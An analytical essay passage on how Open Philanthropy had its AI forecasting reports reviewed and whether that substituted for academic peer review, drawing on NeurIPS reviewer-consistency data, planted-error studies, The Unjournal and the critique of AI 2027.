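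Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022, before awarding the prize, it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

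When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, a staff member replied that the organisation didn't have a single view, and that even the employees on the panel hadn't changed their views "a ton". Others asked which arguments had persuaded which judges. The contest announcement had listed ways an essay might inform a panelist, such as changing an estimate or clarifying a concept, so the judges could have answered in those terms. The results say that the judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, but don't identify those arguments. One commenter worried that the judges' work would be wasted because no one else could tell what the judges had learned from the essays.

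The staff member also said it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy, since the judges had been looking for the best challenges to its worldview. This only partly explains the pattern. The panel's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from 10% to 45%, and these could also be too low, so a good challenge could have argued that AGI would come sooner. A commenter's list of good entries that had received little attention included Hobbhahn's essay, which discussed Cotra's model and gave a median of 2036.

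Yudkowsky later said he could have predicted the result. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that an institution that wants to look daring, but whose opinions aren't extreme enough, will reward critics for arguing in the direction it finds comfortable. He suspected that superforecasters could sense this too. Someone replied that forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards its estimates, but the superforecasters had been far more sceptical than its staff. The same person thought Open Philanthropy had run the contest only because FTX had started one and then collapsed, and hadn't been excited by the entries.

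Six winners are too few to establish a bias, especially since nobody has counted how many of the 135 entries argued for higher risk or earlier dates. There is also a simpler explanation than Yudkowsky's. Most of the good essays may have been sceptical because people who already agreed with Open Philanthropy had less reason to enter.

Carlsmith changed his view only slightly after reading the superforecasters' reviews of his report. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the tournament gave some reason to be cautious about deferring to superforecasters. In 2022 its superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the most expensive of 2050 to cost $300 million. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that someone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Her forecast was fairly good and theirs was very bad, so a funder would have done worse by deferring to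 them on this question.

### Did dissent affect the funding?

Yudkowsky published his post on 20 December 2025. He had been telling people privately that Open Philanthropy's bad forecasts had controlled its funding, and felt guilty that nobody had been able to check the claim. His examples of these forecasts were Cotra's draft and Carlsmith's power-seeking report. He recalled staff telling him in person that the reports represented the organisation's view, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, should expect funding decisions based on roughly those premises.

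He asked for evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He wanted to know whether people who expected AI within 30 years, and put the chance of ruin above 10%, had ever had power over substantial funding, and whether Open Philanthropy had ever used its reputation to promote their views. He would not count permission to disagree in internal discussions, or public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within the week, just as passengers are starting to head for the lifeboats.

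#### Evidence that it did

In one detailed reply, a commenter who appears to be the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter added that many staff held such views, and that even those who didn't often thought money would do more good if AI came early. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause.

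This reply depends on distinguishing a forecast from the decisions that follow from it. Suppose a funder thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI comes early, but that a grant to prepare for early AI would do ten times as much good in that case as any grant could do if AI came late. The expected benefit of preparing for early AI is then $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, against $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for late AI. The funder should prefer the first grant even though it thinks AI will probably come late. So we can't tell from Cotra's median what Open Philanthropy paid for.

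Another reply is evidently by Karnofsky, since the writer describes overseeing the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He said he spent significant time in those years on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which he felt was plenty to justify urgent action. By late 2025 he put the chance of its arriving by about 2031 above 50%, and he conceded that Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in an earlier exchange.

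He didn't concede that better forecasts would have led to better grants. People with short timelines had often wanted him to spend more on alignment research, less on policy, and generally to give money away as fast as possible, and he still thought much of that advice was wrong. His view is plausible, but he answered Yudkowsky's question with recollections and gave no examples of grants he had made because of the short-timeline scenarios. A list of those grants would have been a more direct answer.

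Open Philanthropy's procedures also left room for dissenters. Karnofsky explained in *Three key issues I've changed my mind about*, an essay partly about how he came to take AI risk more seriously, that the organisation deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers when it chose grants. A program officer who thought Cotra's date was too late could therefore, in principle, have acted on that belief.

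#### Evidence that it didn't

Some of the replies support Yudkowsky. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's beliefs around 2020. But he denied that Open Philanthropy pressed those beliefs on grantees. He had been frustrated when a staff member he asked for an opinion declined to give it, so that grantees wouldn't adapt their views to the funder's.

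Two commenters recalled that concern about outside perceptions had affected how much Open Philanthropy gave and what people close to it would say publicly. One said Open Philanthropy had written that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and had chosen the lowest figure partly because of what a larger grant would signal. The other remembered a private talk that about two people close to Open Philanthropy gave in 2018. The speakers reportedly took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous.

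The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thought that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Toby Ord, a colleague of his at Oxford, described an exercise in 2017 in which eight people, mostly staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, gave median dates for AGI:

$$2024,\ 2032,\ 2034,\ 2034,\ 2034,\ 2035,\ 2054,\ 2079$$

The middle of these is 2034. Ord offered the exercise as evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford, and it is good evidence of what people there believed. It is less helpful to Open Philanthropy on the question of publicity, because if many of the people around Open Philanthropy privately expected AI in the 2030s, its best-known public forecast gave outsiders a misleading idea of their views.

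Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded by the claims about funding. He answered that the important question was whether people would have taken the danger more seriously without Open Philanthropy, and that researchers whose funder thinks AI is probably far off tend to write papers that do more harm than good. He had originally asked a different question, whether dissenters controlled money. The replies gave him some reason to think they did, mostly testimony from people who had been involved.

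None of these accounts traces a grant to a commissioned review. They describe what staff and advisers already believed, so they could all be true even if the reviewers had no influence.

The review process may have delayed a forecast that Yudkowsky would have preferred. Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, which implied an earlier date than Cotra's draft, came out about two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the model said that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features, testing the results and responding to feedback. This account is evidence against any suspicion that Open Philanthropy waited to publish until short timelines were respectable.

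## Was this an adequate substitute for academic peer review?

Open Philanthropy did better than most journals at showing readers what experts thought of a report, but much worse at making authors act on those opinions. Readers of the growth report's reviews learned more than they would have from a journal's acceptance. But knowing only that experts had reviewed the report was less informative than knowing a journal had accepted it, because none of those experts could have rejected it.

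### One function at a time

| Function | Journal or conference | Open Philanthropy | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | an editor, sometimes from the author's suggestions | the author or the author's employer | journal |
| Stopping or delaying publication | the editor can refuse | nobody outside could | journal |
| Requiring revision | the editor can make it a condition | the author decided | journal |
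| Showing readers the reports | some do, many don't | often, with the author's replies | Open Philanthropy |
| Correcting errors later | dated notices, usually slow | quick edits, with no regular system | neither |
| Reviewers' time | about 2 hours to 15 hours | 7 hours in the one known case | about equal |

Open Philanthropy had a stake in its reports, whereas journal editors, though they sometimes choose reviewers badly, usually have none in the papers they handle. Open Philanthropy's stake mattered least for the growth report, which most of the academic economists on the reviewer list read as outsiders, and most for the power-seeking report, whose reviewers came largely from AI safety and effective altruism.

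The clearest difference from academic peer review is that the reviewers had no veto. In the discussion of Bouchard's *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026), Thorstad recalled that some of Open Philanthropy's academic reviews were unenthusiastic and that the organisation didn't always act on them. Davidson may have delayed his takeoff report to answer feedback, but that was his choice.

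A journal has limited power to block a paper, though, because a rejected author can go elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the roughly 1,260 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2014, and found where 680 of them had ended up. A journal could have declined to publish an Open Philanthropy report under its name, but it could not have stopped Open Philanthropy from posting the report on its own website.

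Compulsory revision would probably have made more difference. Davidson rewrote parts of the growth report in response to Korinek, but he and Jones stopped exchanging messages before they had settled their dispute about how easily one task can substitute for another. An editor could have required Davidson to publish the result under both men's assumptions, but nobody at Open Philanthropy had that role.

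Open Philanthropy was more open about its reviews than is common in academia. Even NeurIPS, which is fairly open, released reviews of accepted papers in 2021 but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. Open Philanthropy published Vollrath's estimate of 0% next to a report that gave a far higher number. Its record has gaps, such as reviews it withheld because the reviewer did not give permission, but the usual academic practice is to publish no reviews at all.

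Neither system corrects errors well. Journal corrections are dated and state what was wrong, but they are slow. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) studied corrections from 1993 to 2014 and reports that they took 233 days at *Nature*, 232 at *PNAS* and 136 at *Science*. Open Philanthropy could correct a web page the day an error was found, but one of Davidson's worked examples still has the wrong fraction, and Carlsmith doubled his estimate of the risk in a note that gave no reason.

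The time reviewers spend on a paper varies widely by field. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* cites a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) in which reviewers took about 109 minutes per paper, or 117 after training. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician who took part in the discussion of Bouchard's proposal, had spent 10 to 15 hours on her most recent review. The seven hours reported by the growth reviewer fall between these figures, but the growth report was 95 pages long, and few journal articles are that long.

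### Two committees, one paper

Academic peer review also makes mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare Open Philanthropy with a journal that always gets things right. NeurIPS tested the reliability of its reviews in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment, and each handled its copy in the normal way. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results from the two years.

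| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| One accepted, one did not | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figure assumes that each committee accepts papers at random at the usual rate. In 2021 that rate was 22.7%, so the committees would disagree about

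$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35.1\%$$

of the papers. The real committees did better than that, but not by a great deal. For 24 papers, every member of one committee agreed on a decision and every member of the other agreed on the opposite one. There were also four papers that one committee accepted and the conference then rejected because of what it considered a fatal flaw.

The committees would have agreed even less if NeurIPS had been more selective. If it had accepted only the papers that committees wanted to highlight, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with three in common. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a newer simulation, closely matches the 2021 disagreement rate when each paper has three reviewers.

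Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the conference had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was therefore opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

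They also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if the conclusion is right, peer review is best at identifying poor work. Open Philanthropy's reports may not have needed much of that, since even the critical reviewers mostly treated them as serious work.

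The growth report shows how much could have depended on luck. Suppose an editor had picked two reviewers at random from Korinek, Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl. The chance of getting both of the strongest sceptics, Jones and Vollrath, is one in six, and so is the chance of getting neither. The journal might have received two hostile reports or two fairly friendly ones about the same manuscript. (A sceptic can still recommend publication, of course.)

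### Errors planted on purpose

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so some researchers have tested accuracy by inserting known errors into papers and counting how many the reviewers found.

The overview *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer noticed more than five. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. All received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors, and some reviewers received training between papers. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference, and Cochrane's review of ten studies reaches only a slightly more favorable conclusion about it.

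A journal has more than one reviewer, which helps. If each of three reviewers independently finds 30% of the errors, together they find

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

That is optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. Peer review may catch fewer errors in machine learning than in medicine. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

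Reviewers also miss many real errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. People checked 316 of the flags and found that 83% were right, so papers probably averaged about four real mistakes that reviewers had missed. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how readers understood the results. In NeurIPS papers, the average number of flags rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

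AI systems have since become good at this kind of checking. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and also tested the systems on clean copies, where most had false-positive rates below 10%.

| Test | Reviewers | Errors planted | Errors found |
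|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 people | 9 major ones in each of 3 papers | 29% to 33% on average |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 90 in copies of 5 papers | 60% |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 in 10 papers | 30% to 71%; 93% together |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI systems | 357 in 30 preprints | best result 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |

People and AI systems reviewed different papers, so the rows can't be compared directly. The best system in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper, but it made 512 comments on ten papers, and an author would have had to work out which ones mattered. A publisher no longer needs a journal to find slips like the wrong fraction in Davidson's example.

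It is less clear that people or AI would have found what went wrong in Cotra's forecast. Her thin research on algorithms and lack of ranges are closer to omissions than to wrong statements, and the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. Planted-error studies provide little evidence on whether reviewers can judge an uncertain input to a forecast, which is mainly what Open Philanthropy needed its reviewers to do.

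Academic reviewers also increasingly use language models. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers either to a total ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to decisions. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway.

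### Thorstad's objections

Open Philanthropy's own process is still open to objections. Thorstad, who reviewed the power-seeking report and gave one of the lowest estimates, raised several in *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023), a blog post about how effective altruists form their beliefs. He argued that independent experts can reject an academic paper or demand changes, whereas effective altruists often publish without any vetting. When they do commission reviews, he wrote, the reviewers often lack doctorates or much of a publication record, share the movement's outlook, and have no power over the text.

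The complaint about reviewers' qualifications doesn't fit Davidson's reports well, since Halpern, Hájek, Jones and Korinek would be plausible referees for any journal. The complaint about outlook fits the power-seeking report much better, and the complaint about power is true of every report in the series.

Thorstad also argued that money biases opinion even when nobody intends it to, because funders look for and reward work that agrees with them. This could affect the choice of reviewers. The hope of future grants is probably a bigger problem than any fee Open Philanthropy may have paid, because it gives reviewers a reason to be gentle, whereas they receive a fee whatever they write.

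He also worried that such authors tend to cite one another's unrefereed work, which can make a few people's opinion look like a consensus. Open Philanthropy's reports did rely on one another in this way, and a referee could reasonably have asked Davidson to show his growth forecast without the input from Cotra's unfinished draft.

Public comments only partly make up for all this, because the commenters are self-selected. People who discuss a forecast on LessWrong already think that forecasting AI is worth their time. They are good at debating specific inputs, as readers did when they questioned Cotra's figures, but they are less likely to challenge an assumption that nearly everyone on the site shares. An economist who thinks the whole subject is silly is unlikely to see the discussion.

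Publishing reviews doesn't guarantee that people know about them. Bouchard proposed that effective altruist organisations pay outside experts to review their drafts, and learned only from Thorstad's comment that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academic reviews. Bouchard also suggested that experts review research proposals, before the authors have done most of the work. That might have helped Cotra more than any review of the finished draft, because an expert who saw how little time she planned to spend on algorithms could have told her to spend more.

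### Could a journal have done the job?

Karnofsky answered such criticism by saying that no field of experts studies these questions, so an editor would have had nobody suitable to ask. This is fairly convincing for the power-seeking report, which combines machine learning, politics and ethics, but much less so for the growth report. Economists had already written about whether AI could cause explosive growth, and Open Philanthropy found several who could assess Davidson's models in detail. It could have submitted that part of the argument to an economics journal and published the rest itself.

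Journals are also slow. Torres Latorre said that the whole process usually takes at least six months and sometimes years. Within two years of releasing her draft, Cotra had moved her median date by a decade, so a slow journal might have published a forecast that she no longer believed. But Open Philanthropy was sometimes slow too, as with the long revision of the takeoff report.

The reports' length made it hard to submit them for academic peer review. NeurIPS papers have at most about ten pages of main text, and even the main part of Davidson's growth report is three times as long. An author could shorten a report or split it into several papers, but would then have to leave out many of the assumptions that readers most needed to examine.

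The best reply is that readers can learn more from published disagreement than from acceptance. The 2021 NeurIPS figures give a rough idea of how informative acceptance is. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Acceptance is useful information, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to believe a particular number. Jones's review does, because it shows that the forecast depends on how easily tasks can replace one another.

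This reply assumes that people read the reviews. Acceptance is useful mainly to people who won't read them and would otherwise have to rely on summaries like Karnofsky's.

Authors can use both systems. Open Philanthropy could have released a report with its reviews straight away and submitted a shorter version to a journal afterwards, without making readers wait for the journal.

### The Unjournal

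The Unjournal, a nonprofit run by the economist David Reinstein, already separates review from both the author and the publisher. Its team selects publicly available research and chooses experts to evaluate it. It pays them at least $200, or $400 if they are experienced, and aims for an average of at least $450. The evaluators, who may stay anonymous, each write a report and rate the work on several scales. The Unjournal publishes the reports and ratings with any reply from the authors, who can still submit the work to a journal.

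A good comparison is its evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones that Davidson discussed at length. The final version came out in 2019 as a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. The evaluators were Seth Benzell, an economist who studies automation, and Trammell, who had reviewed both of Davidson's 2021 reports. Both signed their evaluations.

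Benzell gave the paper 80 overall on The Unjournal's scale of 0 to 100, with a 90% interval of 70 to 90. Trammell gave it 92, with an interval of 80 to 100. Both gave its methods 80. When asked what kind of journal it deserved, on a scale where 5 is the very best, Benzell answered 4 and Trammell 5. A reader can take in these ratings much faster than Davidson's exchange with Vollrath.

Benzell mainly criticized the model for assuming a constant saving rate. Young people save out of their wages, and older people spend their savings. If automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, people may save and reinvest less, and in some models this makes future generations poorer. The objection is also relevant to Davidson's report, because his feedback loop depends on people investing output in more AI systems.

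Trammell had nearly the opposite complaint, that the paper barely stated its most dramatic result, which could have been the headline. In its model, fully automating both production and research always makes output reach infinity in finite time. One of the paper's authors was Benjamin Jones, who told Davidson that explosive growth was very unlikely.

Trammell also found five mistakes, in addition to five that the authors had already corrected in an online copy, and the authors now provide a corrected proof of one of their results. None of the mistakes overturned the main conclusions. The authors thanked both evaluators in February 2023 and agreed with all their points. So a chapter by three prominent economists, from a leading academic press, had at least ten mistakes in it, and some of them came to light only because somebody paid for a second look. (Chapters in conference volumes may get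 lighter refereeing than journal articles.)

The Unjournal's approach would have fixed two weaknesses in Open Philanthropy's process. Someone other than the publisher would have chosen the reviewers, who would have given ratings on a common scale. The Unjournal also has a separate stream for reports that aren't aimed at academic journals. But it can't veto publication either, and it can't require revisions. It also faces the problem of a small field, as the choice of Trammell shows. Its funding has come from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk.

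### AI 2027

AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, is an example of a forecast that received detailed criticism only after its release. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with a model of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, were among the authors. They had asked many people for comments beforehand but did not publish reviews with the scenario.

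In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the model and its code. One of the main targets was an assumption about the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, then infinitely many doublings take only

$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10T$$

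If the first doubling took five months, AI could therefore do tasks of any length after 50 months, no matter how short the tasks it started with. titotal argued that much of the forecast came from the shape of the curve, and that the evidence for that shape was weak. Lifland replied publicly, and the group later built a new model.

The critique was as thorough as any review Open Philanthropy commissioned, and the authors did not pay for it. But it appeared about two months after AI 2027, when many readers had already formed an opinion. In contrast, economists' objections to Davidson's growth report were available with the report. Cotra's draft was more like AI 2027, because its most useful critics also worked from the public files after release.

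The two kinds of reviewers catch different problems, since an economist answering a questionnaire is unlikely to run the code, and a blogger who does may not know the literature on growth. Open Philanthropy used both for some reports, though it mostly relied on people like the blogger to come forward on their own.

### Later academic publication

Carlsmith's power-seeking report is the clearest case of one that later reached an academic publisher. He wrote a shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025 in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of staff writings includes the shorter version with a link to the longer report. No other report in the series has a journal version next to it in that list, but the list is a reading guide and not a record of publications.

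The most obvious change is that the new version is shorter. Carlsmith kept the central argument, that creating agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", but cut much of the supporting discussion. Academic presses don't normally publish their referees' reports, so readers can't tell which changes a referee asked for. They can still read the original reviews of the longer version and Carlsmith's replies.

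One of the book's three editors was Thorstad, among the most sceptical of those reviewers.
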